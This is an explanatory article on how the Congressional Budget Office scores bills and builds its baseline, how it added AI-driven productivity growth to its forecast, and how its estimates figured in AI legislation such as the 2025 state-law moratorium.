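# The Congressional Budget Office and AI policy in Congress

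## What the Congressional Budget Office does and the rules it follows

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a nonpartisan agency of the United States Congress. Its staff of about 270, mostly economists and policy analysts, project the federal budget and the economy and estimate what bills would cost. Congress created the office in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974 to have a source of budget figures outside the executive branch, where the president's Office of Management and Budget produces its own. CBO considers artificial intelligence (AI) in its economic forecast, which now includes some extra growth from AI, and in its estimates for bills that deal with the technology. These figures follow the same rules as estimates for bills on other subjects, such as farming, and readers who don't know the rules can easily misread the figures.

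### Who runs CBO and who can ask it for work

The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate jointly appoint CBO's director for a four-year term, after considering recommendations from the two chambers' Budget Committees. They can reappoint a director, and a director whose term has expired may serve until a successor takes office. Under the 1974 act, they must choose the director without regard to party, and the director must hire staff the same way. CBO has had ten directors, according to *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (CBO, 2026).

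CBO works for every committee of Congress, but the act gives priority to the Budget Committees, then to the committees that write spending and tax bills. A committee's chair or ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) can request a report, as can the leaders of either party, so the minority can get numbers the majority would rather not see. CBO helps individual members if time allows, usually with a preliminary view by phone or email. Much of CBO's preliminary work is confidential. Committee staff send CBO a draft bill, see a rough cost, and change the draft before anyone outside has read it, so some of CBO's influence on a bill never appears in the public record.

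CBO makes no policy recommendations because, in its view, choosing a policy involves value judgments that are not the agency's to make. Its estimates are advisory. The Budget Committees decide whether a bill breaks a budget rule, and they generally rely on CBO's numbers but do not have to.

By law, CBO must use estimates from the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), a committee with members from both chambers, for any change to income, payroll, estate and gift, or excise taxes. A "CBO score" of a bill that is mostly tax cuts is therefore mostly JCT's work. CBO itself estimates changes to spending, customs duties, fees, fines and the money the Federal Reserve sends to the Treasury. For the 2022 reconciliation bill, JCT estimated the tax credits for clean energy and CBO estimated the grants.

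### The baseline

CBO compares each bill with its baseline, a projection of the budget and the economy if current laws generally stay unchanged. The agency first forecasts the economy, then uses that forecast to project revenue from each major source and spending for every federal account over ten years. It calculates deficits and debt from those projections. Each baseline has cutoff dates for the laws it includes. In the February 2026 baseline (CBO, 2026), the economic forecast reflected laws in place on December 3, 2025, and trade policy as of November 20, while the budget projections included laws up to January 14, 2026.

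"Current law" is not quite accurate, though. Section 257 of the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985 orders CBO to depart from it in several places, and CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) put a price on the departures in the January 2025 baseline, for the years 2026 to 2035:

- CBO must assume that most programs spending more than $50 million a year carry on after they expire. This added $1.8 trillion of spending, of which food assistance (SNAP) made up $1.1 trillion.
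- It must assume that the government pays entitlements in full even when the trust fund behind them runs dry. This added $1.7 trillion, mostly for Social Security, whose retirement fund CBO expects to run out in 2033.
- It must assume that expiring excise taxes dedicated to trust funds, such as those on fuel, continue. This added $0.4 trillion of revenue.

The net effect is $3.1 trillion of projected deficits, before any interest. For discretionary spending, which Congress has to appropriate each year, CBO also has to take the latest full-year amount and raise it with inflation. Without that rule, the projected deficit would be tens of trillions of dollars smaller and useless as a guide to borrowing.

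The baseline, however, shows most temporary tax cuts expiring on schedule. *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process* (Lynch and Gravelle 2023), a report from the Congressional Research Service, explains that a bill that merely continues an expiring program can show no new spending, because the baseline already includes the program, whereas a bill that continues an expiring tax cut shows its full cost.

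The baseline also includes executive branch actions. When an agency finalizes a rule, CBO counts its full effect at the next update. When the administration has only proposed a change through a clear, official and public step, such as a proposed rule, CBO usually counts 50 percent of its effect, so $10 billion in savings would be recorded as $5 billion. The 50 percent is a convention for handling uncertainty, not an estimate of a particular rule's chance of becoming final. CBO does not count announcements that lack a formal proposal.

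### From a bill to a cost estimate

A cost estimate, or score, shows how a bill would change federal spending and revenues relative to the baseline. CBO must write one for nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and it publishes about a thousand a year.

The analysts take the bill's text as written, without guessing what its sponsors meant or how Congress might amend it later. They work out which programs and revenues the bill affects and how people and institutions would respond. For example, farmers may plant different crops, more or fewer people may claim a benefit, and doctors may provide more or less care when Medicare changes its fees. The analysts then estimate the change in federal spending and revenue for each year over five or ten years and explain the basis for the numbers. They also note any costs the bill would impose on states or private firms, which do not count in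 the federal totals.

Some bills leave important decisions to an agency. The 2022 law on Medicare drug prices gave the health department wide discretion, so CBO had to predict how the department would pick the drugs before it could make an estimate. In such cases, CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. CBO also has very little time to analyze some bills on the House's fast track. Its *Legislation considered under suspension of the Rules of the House of Representatives* (2026) warned that analysts can usually tell whether such a bill affects mandatory spending (the kind that results from standing law) or revenues, but may not be able to tell by how much.

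A conventional estimate includes all those changes in behavior but holds the size of the economy fixed. Lynch and Gravelle gave the example of a rise in the corporate tax rate. The estimate would include revenue lost because companies borrowed more, since the tax code favors debt, but not revenue lost because they invested less and the economy produced less taxable income. CBO has occasionally included changes in the size of the economy without an instruction from Congress. Its estimates for broad immigration bills included the larger labor force, because adding millions of workers without any output would have made little sense.

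Conventional estimates also leave out interest on whatever the bill adds to the debt.

### Dynamic scoring

Dynamic scoring adds a bill's effects on the overall economy to the cost estimate. CBO (2026) described the method, which has a short-run and a long-run part, in a working paper on the 2025 reconciliation act.

CBO models the short-run effects of a policy through demand. It estimates how much of each dollar from a tax cut or benefit people would spend, and then how much that spending would raise total output. When interest rates are well above zero, its central estimate is that an extra dollar of demand raises output by a total of $1.15 over four quarters. Over eight quarters the total falls to $0.50, because the Federal Reserve acts to offset the stimulus and the later effects are negative. For the 2025 act, CBO used only this model for 2025 and 2026, then gradually shifted to its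 long-run model over the next three years.

The long-run model is an equation for what the economy can sustainably produce:

$$Y = A \cdot K^{0.4} \cdot H^{0.6}$$

Here *H* is hours worked, *K* is capital, and *A* is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that neither more labor nor more capital explains. Raise hours by 1 percent and output goes up by about 0.6 percent. For capital the figure is 0.4 percent, and for TFP it is the full 1 percent. (This is why a small assumption about AI and productivity can move a large budget total.)

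CBO examines each provision of a law to see whether it would change hours worked, capital or total factor productivity (TFP). In the 2025 act, lower tax rates on wages and new work requirements raised hours, while immigration enforcement reduced them. Letting firms deduct the full cost of equipment at once made investment cheaper, which raised capital. TFP rose slightly on balance because research, infrastructure and sales of radio spectrum raised it more than lower college enrollment reduced it.

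CBO estimates that each percentage point added to the debt-to-GDP ratio (federal debt held by the public as a share of a year's output) eventually raises the rate on ten-year Treasury notes by almost 0.02 percentage points. A rise of one percentage point in that rate would cut private investment by 4.6 percent. Lower investment reduces capital and output, which changes the debt ratio again, so CBO repeats the calculation until the changes become negligible. In CBO's equations, a lasting rise of one percentage point in total factor productivity growth also raises the economy's underlying interest rate by 2.45 percentage points, before other influences are counted. Faster growth therefore brings in more tax revenue but also raises the government's interest costs.

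At the end CBO converts the new paths for wages, profits and interest rates into changes in revenue and spending.

CBO does this kind of analysis routinely for its own projections. It does so in cost estimates used to enforce budget rules when Congress directs it to, through a House or Senate rule, a provision in a budget resolution, or a request from either Budget Committee. At the start of 2015 the House adopted a rule for "major legislation", meaning bills with a gross budgetary effect of at least 0.25 percent of GDP in any year. Roll Call (2014) put that threshold at about $45 billion and reported that the Budget chairman could designate other bills as major. The rule did not cover appropriations bills, according to *The House's New Rule on Dynamic Scoring* from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a group that campaigns for lower deficits. As of March 2023, Lynch and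 Gravelle found no rule in force that explicitly required dynamic estimates. One applied again in June 2025, when CBO classified the House's reconciliation bill as major legislation under House Rule XIII(8) and had to account for its economic effects "to the extent practicable".

### The 2025 reconciliation act as an example

Public Law 119-21, the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act", became law on July 4, 2025. Republicans used reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass certain fiscal bills by simple majority. The act extended the individual tax cuts of 2017, which were about to expire, added new ones, and cut spending on Medicaid and food assistance. (An earlier version also carried a provision on AI.)

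On July 21, CBO (2025) published its conventional estimate that the act would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over 2025 to 2034, with revenue down $4.5 trillion and spending down $1.1 trillion. Seven months later, CBO's baseline report put the figure at $4.7 trillion with economic feedback included. The feedback accounted for about a tenth of the $1.3 trillion increase.

CRFB's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion* breaks down the difference. Interest on the added debt adds about $0.7 trillion to the first figure, bringing it to $4.1 trillion. Feedback adds only $125 billion, bringing it to $4.2 trillion. The rest comes from moving the window forward a year, to 2026–2035. The older window, 2025–2034, came from the budget resolution Congress used. Because the act passed with three months of fiscal year 2025 left, that window covered little more than nine years of its effects.

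CBO's June 2025 analysis, reproduced by the Dreier Roundtable at Claremont McKenna College, estimated that the House-passed version would add $2.4 trillion to deficits under conventional scoring and $2.8 trillion under the House rule, which includes economic effects. Economic growth would reduce deficits by $85 billion, but higher interest rates would add $441 billion. That increase covers only interest on debt already in the baseline, not interest on the bill's own borrowing. Fortune (2025) blurred this distinction by saying the analysis factored in debt service. With all interest counted, CRFB's *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO* put the total at $3.0 trillion without economic feedback and $3.4 trillion with it.

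| Added deficits | Version | Budget window | Interest | Economic feedback | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.4 trillion | House-passed | 2025–2034 | None | No | Dreier Roundtable |
| $2.8 trillion | House-passed | 2025–2034 | Higher rates on baseline debt only | Yes | Dreier Roundtable |
| $3.4 trillion | House-passed | 2025–2034 | All | Yes | CRFB |
| $3.4 trillion | Enacted | 2025–2034 | None | No | CBO |
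| $4.1 trillion | Enacted | 2025–2034 | On added debt | No | CRFB |
| $4.2 trillion | Enacted | 2025–2034 | All | Yes | CRFB |
| $4.5 trillion | Enacted | 2026–2035 | On added debt | No | CRFB |
| $4.7 trillion | Enacted | 2026–2035 | All | Yes | CRFB |

Note the two figures of $3.4 trillion, which describe different bills and count different things.

Feedback made the act more expensive, even though CBO expected it to raise GDP by an average of 0.7 percent, because higher interest rates apply to a large existing debt. That debt is roughly $32 trillion on CBO's figures for 2026, so an increase of one tenth of a percentage point in the average interest rate costs about $32 billion a year once the Treasury has refinanced the old debt. CBO estimated that over 2025 to 2034, growth would reduce deficits by $280 billion and higher rates would increase them by $405 billion.

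Supporters of dynamic scoring say that ignoring growth biases Congress against bills that encourage work and investment. Opponents reply that the feedback is too uncertain to use, and that holding GDP fixed at least treats every bill alike. Estimates for the 2025 act give the opponents some support, because they differ even on whether the dynamic effect is a cost or a saving. In CRFB's comparison, the Tax Policy Center found a dynamic cost of $100 billion, close to CBO's $125 billion, and the Budget Lab at Yale found one of $1.6 trillion. The Tax Foundation found a saving of $1 trillion, though its model ignores the effect of debt on interest rates, and the White House's economists found a saving of $2.1 trillion. CBO's figure also leaves out later changes in tariffs and immigration policy, which interact with the act, so the agency expects actual outcomes to differ.

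The choice of baseline mattered more than any of this. For the Senate debate, the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee had CBO's baseline adjusted to assume that the expiring tax cuts would continue. *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance, Within an Amendment* (Swagel 2025), a letter from CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, to the committee's senior Democrat, estimated how the bill's tax title would affect deficits from 2025 to 2034 under both baselines. The tax provisions added nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits against CBO's own baseline, but against the Senate's, before interactions with the rest of the bill, they reduced deficits by $0.3 trillion.

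## How CBO put AI into its economic forecast

CBO first studied AI in a report that gave no total for the technology's effect on the budget. About a year later, it first added growth from AI to its economic forecast.

### The December 2024 report

In 2024 the House Budget Committee held a roundtable on AI with Andrew McAfee, a research scientist at MIT, and Jason Payne, a technology officer at Microsoft. The committee also asked CBO for a report, and on December 20 the agency published *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy*. It covers how AI could change the economy and, in turn, the federal budget.

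The first channel is economic growth. If firms produce more with the same workers and equipment, incomes and tax revenue rise. CBO thought the change could be very large. It compared AI's potential to transform society with that of the steam engine and electrification, in a passage that the House Budget Committee (2024) quoted in its announcement.

CBO had mixed evidence on how AI affects jobs and wages. Generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, seemed to help low-skilled workers within an occupation, at least somewhat, while research on earlier kinds of AI had found higher wages for some skilled workers. Which workers gain affects the budget because the government taxes high earners at higher rates and pays many of its benefits to people with low incomes, so two versions of AI that added the same amount to GDP could still lead to different deficits.

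The government itself can also use AI. CBO suggested that AI might help the Internal Revenue Service audit more effectively and collect more of the tax people owe. AI could also reduce fraud, and so improper payments, in Medicare, Medicaid and Social Security. But agencies might also spend more to use the technology, though some AI purchases would replace other spending, such as on the statistical software the government already uses.

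CBO gave no total for the budget effects because it considered their direction, size and timing all uncertain. A total would have required an estimate for every channel, and several could be positive or negative. CBO also had no bill to score, so no rule required it to pick a number. A ten-year economic forecast, however, has to include some rate of growth, and leaving AI out in effect assumes that it adds nothing to the existing trend.

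### The 0.1-point assumption

In its January 2026 forecast, CBO (2026) listed the adoption of generative AI among the factors supporting growth in 2027 and 2028. The February baseline projected that output would be 1 percent higher by 2036 than it would have been without AI, according to *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* (Bove, 2026).

In CBO's forecast, AI adds 0.1 percentage point to the annual growth of total factor productivity (TFP) in the nonfarm business sector over the coming decade, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), which cites the February report. The figure is usually summarized as an addition to growth, without mention of TFP or the sector. CBO has not published a figure for later years, although its long-term projections cover thirty years.

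That sector is about 75 percent of the economy, so 0.1 point of TFP growth directly adds only 0.075 point to GDP growth, or about 0.75 percent of GDP after ten years. The rest of CBO's 1 percent comes from investment, because firms add capital when it becomes more productive. Dynan and her colleagues estimate that 0.5 point of extra TFP growth would raise GDP by about 5 percent after a decade, once investment has responded. At that ratio, 0.1 point would raise GDP by about 1 percent, which matches CBO's figure.

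(Press coverage can confuse matters here. Lawder and Cowan, writing for Reuters, called the effect "only a nominal GDP boost", meaning a small one. In economics, nominal GDP is GDP before any adjustment for inflation, and CBO's figure concerns real output.)

CBO linked the assumption to businesses' growing use of AI. It also projected that business investment would grow by 3.9 percent in 2026, largely because of data centers, advanced computers and the intellectual property that AI requires. CBO listed AI's contribution to growth among the main uncertainties in the forecast, and the 0.1 point is a central estimate that could prove too low or too high.

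CBO's AI assumption is hard to see in the headline growth rate because faster productivity growth and other gains offset forces such as lower immigration, leaving projected real growth for later years roughly the same as in January 2025. CBO now expects the population to grow by 0.3 percent a year, half the rate it projected a year earlier. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that potential GDP, the most the economy can sustainably produce, will grow by 2.1 percent a year through 2030 and by 1.8 percent a year after that. Growth slows because CBO expects output per worker to rise more slowly in the 2030s, even with AI included.

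The 0.1 percentage point that CBO expects AI to add to annual growth is small compared with the uncertainty in its forecast, but large compared with what most policies could add to output. CBO sees a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP growth will average between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year through 2036, a range 24 times as wide as AI's contribution. CBO (2025) estimated that $500 billion of additional federal infrastructure spending, paid for by cutting other spending, would raise GDP by 0.12 percent in 2034. CBO assumes AI will raise GDP by about eight times as much by 2036.

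The February figure still appears to be current. CBO raised its inflation forecast in September 2026 because of the war with Iran, but the letter excerpted in Econbrowser's *CBO on Iran War Costs* (2026) still used the February projections for comparison. CBO director Swagel said in October that the forecast due in early 2027 would incorporate the agency's views on AI and that future growth would be stronger (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). That forecast may replace the 0.1 point figure.

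### What the assumption is worth to the budget

Growth that is 0.1 percentage point faster for ten years compounds to about 1 percent:

$$1.001^{10} \approx 1.010$$

CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects federal revenues of $8.3 trillion in 2036, or 17.8 percent of GDP. That implies GDP of about $46.6 trillion, so an extra 1 percent of GDP would be roughly $465 billion. If the government collected its average 17.8 percent of that, it would gain about $83 billion, less than 3 percent of the $3.1 trillion deficit projected for that year.

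The $83 billion leaves out the rise in interest rates that comes with faster growth. Dynan and her colleagues put CBO's overall estimate at roughly one percentage point on interest rates for each extra point of TFP growth. CBO's baseline has debt at 120 percent of GDP in 2036, or about $56 trillion. Once the Treasury had refinanced all of that debt, an extra 0.1 point of interest would cost $56 billion a year, two-thirds of the revenue gain. Rates could rise less than estimated if AI attracted foreign capital, or more if firms kept borrowing to build computing capacity and power plants. They could also rise before productivity does. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) found that investment in data centers was already pushing rates up, although weaker housing investment was offsetting the pressure for the moment.

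Some spending also rises with productivity. Social Security ties new retirees' benefits to wages, so faster growth makes those benefits larger. Benefits for people who have already retired follow prices, so faster growth doesn't change them. When CBO models faster growth, it also leaves Medicare spending unchanged for the first ten years. Spending therefore rises more slowly than GDP, which accounts for most of the budget improvement over a longer period. In a scenario with 0.5 point of extra TFP growth, Dynan and her colleagues found that debt after thirty years was lower by 39 percent of GDP, and that 30 of those points came from spending other than interest growing more slowly than GDP. They warn that the gain may be partly illusory because Congress has tended to keep defense and many other programs roughly stable as a share of GDP, and so might well spend more as the economy grew.

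Revenue also depends on who receives the extra income. CBO expects payroll taxes, which fall on wages, to raise 5.7 percent of GDP in 2036, and the corporate income tax only 1.2 percent. If none of the $465 billion went to wages, the government would lose the payroll tax share, about $27 billion of the $83 billion, before any change in income taxes. The Budget Lab at Yale modeled such a shift and found, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), that an AI boom would improve the budget by less than one might expect, because income would probably move away from workers, whom the United States taxes at relatively high rates.

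CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, published in April 2026, estimates how four changes to the agency's economic forecast would each increase deficits. Taken separately, the changes would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits over 2027 to 2036, which total $24.4 trillion in the baseline. Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports CBO's productivity result in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. A sustained change of 0.1 percentage point in productivity growth moves ten-year deficits by roughly $300 billion.

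The AI assumption is also 0.1 point, so the government would have to borrow about $300 billion more than in the baseline if AI added nothing. That is 1.2 percent of the projected deficits and less than the $0.5 trillion that CBO attributes to the administration's immigration actions over 2026 to 2035. By simple arithmetic, the extra revenue from AI adds up to about $410 billion over the decade if revenue grows steadily between CBO's figures for 2027 and 2036. Interest and benefits may offset some of that revenue, which would explain the lower net figure of $300 billion.

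### The objection that CBO moved too early

Luck argues that CBO and other forecasters have started counting on gains that the data do not yet show. Output per hour grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022. Optimists read the increase as an early result of new technology, but output per hour also rises when firms produce the same amount with fewer hours. In Luck's figures, growth in labor input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year while output growth barely changed. Investment in capital slowed too, which would be unexpected if firms were replacing labor with machines. Once Luck accounts for the slowdown in labor, the part of productivity growth that could be attributed to technology is slightly negative.

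Luck's explanation is labor hoarding. Firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did, and later let their workforces shrink relative to output. To test this, Luck compared industries using six measures of exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. None predicted which industries cut back on labor after 2022 or where productivity growth sped up through 2024. The amount of labor an industry had hoarded did predict the cutbacks, even with the AI measures in the same regression.

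The current economy also looks different from the internet boom. From 1995 to 2000, output grew by about 5 percent a year, well above its usual 3 percent, and productivity rose too. Now output is growing at its old pace and hours worked are lagging, which is closer to the pattern in the recovery after the 2009 recession.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version of TFP that removes the effect of firms working their existing staff and equipment harder. This measure grew by 0.07 percent over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by roughly 2.5 percent. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve Board economists, similarly concluded that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appeared small so far and that the recent pickup probably had causes older than the spread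 of generative AI.

This is good evidence that AI did not cause the productivity gains of 2022 to 2025. It is weaker evidence against CBO's assumption, which concerns what happens as more businesses adopt AI. Luck's industry data end in 2024, before the release of many systems that firms now use. Luck also says the results can only rule out effects large enough to show up across whole industries. An effect of 0.1 percentage point a year would be very hard to detect in such data.

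Luck estimates that the government would borrow an additional $1.1 trillion over ten years if half of the slowdown in labor reverses, and $2.2 trillion if all of it does. At $300 billion for each 0.1 point, the larger figure corresponds to productivity growth about 0.7 point a year lower than forecast, or seven times the AI assumption. So the $2.2 trillion is the added borrowing if CBO is wrong about the whole pickup in productivity since 2022. CBO's baseline carries some of that risk because the agency expects faster productivity growth than in the past decade, but it would carry that risk even if CBO had left AI out of its forecast.

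(The same sum appears with the opposite sign in Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, which covers a separate study of how much AI could reduce deficits. Longer lives, a smaller labor force and an AI arms race could take back some of those savings.)

### The objection that the number is too small

Other forecasters expect much faster productivity growth than CBO does. According to Fortune (2026), the median economist in a survey expected labor productivity to grow by 2.5 percent a year with moderate adoption of AI. The Budget Lab at Yale put that rate into a small model of the economy for the next five years. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that the deficit in the model was 3.7 percent of GDP in 2035 instead of 6.2 percent, and debt stayed at about 100 percent of GDP. The administration is even more optimistic,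 forecasting 3 percent growth based on productivity growth of 2.9 percent, according to the American Action Forum's *Productivity and Politics*.

The surveyed economists expect annual productivity growth to be 0.7 percentage point faster than the 1.8 percent average of the past decade. That figure is not directly comparable to CBO's 0.1 point because it covers every reason for productivity to speed up, while CBO's covers only AI, and CBO's forecast includes other sources of faster productivity growth. The Yale result also assumes that workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones fairly gradually, with the economy at full employment, and that the government does not spend heavily to support them.

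Even much faster growth might not stabilize the debt. At the October conference where Swagel discussed the next forecast, the president of the Minneapolis Fed, Neel Kashkari, asked how much growth that would take. Swagel's rough answer was 5 to 6 percent a year after inflation, or 7 to 8 percent before it, with interest rates at 4 to 5 percent. A standard approximation shows where numbers of that size come from:

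$$\Delta d \approx p + (r - g)\,d$$

Here *d* is the debt-to-GDP ratio, *p* is the deficit excluding interest as a share of GDP, *r* is the average interest rate, and *g* is GDP growth without adjusting for inflation. CBO puts *d* at about 1 and *p* at 2.6 percent in 2026, so *g* must exceed *r* by about 2.6 percentage points for the debt ratio to stop rising. This approximation holds *p* fixed, whereas in the Yale model growth also shrinks *p* over time because revenue rises faster than spending. That is partly why the Yale model can stabilize debt with much less growth.

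There is also a historical argument for a small number. Dynan and her colleagues cite work by the economist Charles Jones showing that output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even as several major technologies arrived. On that view, past growth already includes a steady supply of new inventions, and AI may partly replace older sources of growth that are running out. AI's total contribution could then be much larger than the 0.1 point it adds to the trend. The weakness of the argument is that it assumes AI will resemble earlier technologies, which people who expect much faster growth dispute.

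The data for 2026 count against a large productivity boom from AI having already happened, but they cannot distinguish an effect of 0.1 point from none. Output per hour rose by about 2.5 percent in the year to the first quarter, the rate the surveyed economists expect, but almost none of the increase remains after the San Francisco Fed adjusts for firms working their staff and machines harder. Swagel said in October that CBO had detected a rise in TFP, which is compatible with the Fed's result if CBO's measure does not make the same adjustment. Real GDP grew at a rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter, and Reuters' headline *US growth boosted by AI, but no sign of a turning point* (2026) fairly described the evidence. The data are also a poor guide to the next ten years, since Carollo and his colleagues found that most firms were still using AI lightly or not at all.

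## How CBO's work enters decisions about AI

The baseline CBO uses for every bill includes the growth it expects from AI. But its estimates for bills about AI mostly concern ordinary costs such as salaries and grants, and the sums are often small.

### Cost estimates for AI bills

On April 22, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill against foreign entities that illicitly extract technical details of American AI models to copy them or train their own. Federal agencies would have to identify the offenders, who would then face export controls and sanctions. The Commerce Department would share information about such threats with American owners of AI models. CBO published its estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), five weeks after the committee approved the bill.

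Based on similar federal programs, CBO concluded that running the online platforms for sharing information about threats and writing the required reports would take the equivalent of five full-time employees. With operating expenses, which must account for most of the total given the small staff, the cost is $7 million a year from 2027, or $35 million through 2031. This spending is "subject to appropriation", which means that Congress would have to provide the money in a later spending bill. If it didn't, the agencies would have new duties but no extra funds for them.

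The bill's direct effect on the deficit comes from penalties. CBO expected the government to deny more export licenses and to fine more people for breaking export laws. Fines count as revenue, and agencies can spend part of them without a further appropriation. Because CBO expected the bill to affect very few additional people, it estimated that deficits would fall by a net total of less than $500,000 over the whole period to 2036.

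The last part of the estimate covers costs outside the federal budget. Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, CBO reports whether a bill imposes duties on state and local governments or on the private sector, and whether the cost exceeds a threshold. The bill would require American firms to monitor and report more foreign transactions, block some assets and give up business with sanctioned parties. CBO expected the lost income to fall well below the private-sector threshold, which is $214 million for 2026.

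Grant programs cost more, and their cost estimates are easier to misquote. H.R. 5351 would authorize $5.3 billion from 2027 to 2031, about $1.1 billion a year, for the National Science Foundation to fund AI scholarships, research on AI in education and a pilot program for schoolteachers. Because grants pay out slowly, CBO estimated spending of $42 million in the first year and a total of $2.8 billion by the end of 2031, with another $2.1 billion later. All of this spending again depends on appropriations. A reporter could accurately give the bill's cost as $5.3 billion or $2.8 billion, or say that the bill itself provides no money.

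In one of its smaller estimates, CBO (2025) found that the TAKE IT DOWN Act would cost about $4 million over five years. The act covers intimate images published without consent, including AI deepfakes. The estimate was one of 17 in a single document on consumer and commerce bills.

For some AI bills, CBO's statement on mandates is more relevant than its cost estimate because the bills would preempt state laws, meaning that states could no longer enforce them. CBO treats preemption as a mandate on state governments. It did so for S. 278, a 2025 bill on children's access to social media, and found that the mandates' total cost would stay below that year's thresholds of $103 million for governments and $206 million for the private sector. Under the 1995 act, a mandate's cost to a state is what the state would have to spend or the revenue it would lose. A state that can no longer enforce a safety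 law may not have to spend more or lose revenue, so a ban on state AI laws could have a very low mandate cost even if those laws were important.

### Why no bill gets credit for growth already in the baseline

CBO measures a bill against a baseline that already includes the growth it expects from AI, so a sponsor cannot use that growth to pay for an AI bill. Suppose the size of the economy in 2036 would be 100 without AI and is about 101 in CBO's baseline. If a bill promotes AI but businesses adopt it no faster than CBO already expects, the economy is also about 101 with the bill, and the bill's effect is zero. The baseline also includes the extra tax revenue from AI, so projected deficits would be larger without that revenue.

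A bill that raised the figure to 101.2 could get credit for the additional 0.2 only in a dynamic estimate, because a conventional estimate holds the size of the economy fixed. CBO would also need evidence that the bill caused the difference. Similarly, a law that slowed the adoption of AI would look more expensive in a dynamic estimate than in a conventional one.

Outside groups don't have to work the way CBO does. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, estimated that federal preemption of state AI laws would produce $561 billion in additional federal revenue. Even spread over ten years, that is more than the roughly $410 billion that all the AI growth in CBO's forecast would bring in. To reach a similar figure, CBO would have to conclude that removing state laws would add more to the economy than it now expects from AI altogether.

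### The moratorium on state AI laws

Federal preemption of state AI laws came closest to becoming law in the 2025 reconciliation bill. The House version would have barred states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI for ten years, with exceptions such as criminal law.

The obstacle was the Byrd rule, which lets any senator object to a provision of a reconciliation bill that changes neither spending nor revenue, or whose budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to its policy. It takes 60 votes to set the objection aside. The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advises on whether a provision complies.

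The House drafters placed the ban on state AI rules beside $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. According to IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, they did this deliberately, because a policy has a better chance under the Byrd rule when it is attached to spending. But Weil (2025) argued in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* that nobody could plausibly call a nationwide ban a necessary condition of upgrading one department's technology.

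Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States would have to pause enforcement of their AI laws to receive funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion program to which the bill added $500 million. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains that Cruz made the change in anticipation of a ruling against the House text.

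CBO's main contribution to the AI moratorium was its estimate that individual parts of the section would have a small budgetary impact. The provision got through because those parts now had such a score, according to Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025). Axios' sources also credited a new $25 million set-aside for AI infrastructure contracts. A score above zero helps a provision meet the Byrd rule's first test, which is whether it changes spending or revenue. The second test is whether that change is merely incidental, and senators rely on the parliamentarian's advice for this, not on CBO.

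Cruz's office also cited CBO in a dispute over how much money the condition covered. Democratic committee staff thought it could apply to the entire $42 billion program. A spokesperson for Cruz answered that the government had already obligated all the existing funds and that CBO had confirmed the condition applied only to the new $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disputed this. Arnold and Bullock (2025), two legal analysts, concluded that a court would most likely apply the plain text to all $42.45 billion. CBO's view could not have settled the dispute, because CBO interprets bills to predict federal spending and courts don't have to follow its interpretation.

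MacDonough cleared Cruz's version over the weekend of June 21, then reopened her review. Her second ruling allowed the provision as long as the text made plain that the conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

The moratorium was now eligible for the bill, but Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* describes opposition to it from both parties in both chambers. Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025) reports that on July 1, 99 senators, including Cruz, voted for an amendment from Cantwell and the Republican Marsha Blackburn to remove it. Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie to pass the rest of the bill. CBO's estimate helped the moratorium meet the Senate's rules but had little to do with its defeat.

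The idea has since returned as ordinary legislation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a draft House bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The Byrd rule doesn't apply to an ordinary bill, so its sponsors don't need to attach federal money to it, but the bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

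### What members ask CBO about AI

In the written questions they send after hearings, members show little interest in how AI might affect the budget. After an April 2025 hearing, members of a House appropriations subcommittee asked CBO about cybersecurity costs, its workload and coal royalties, but not about AI.

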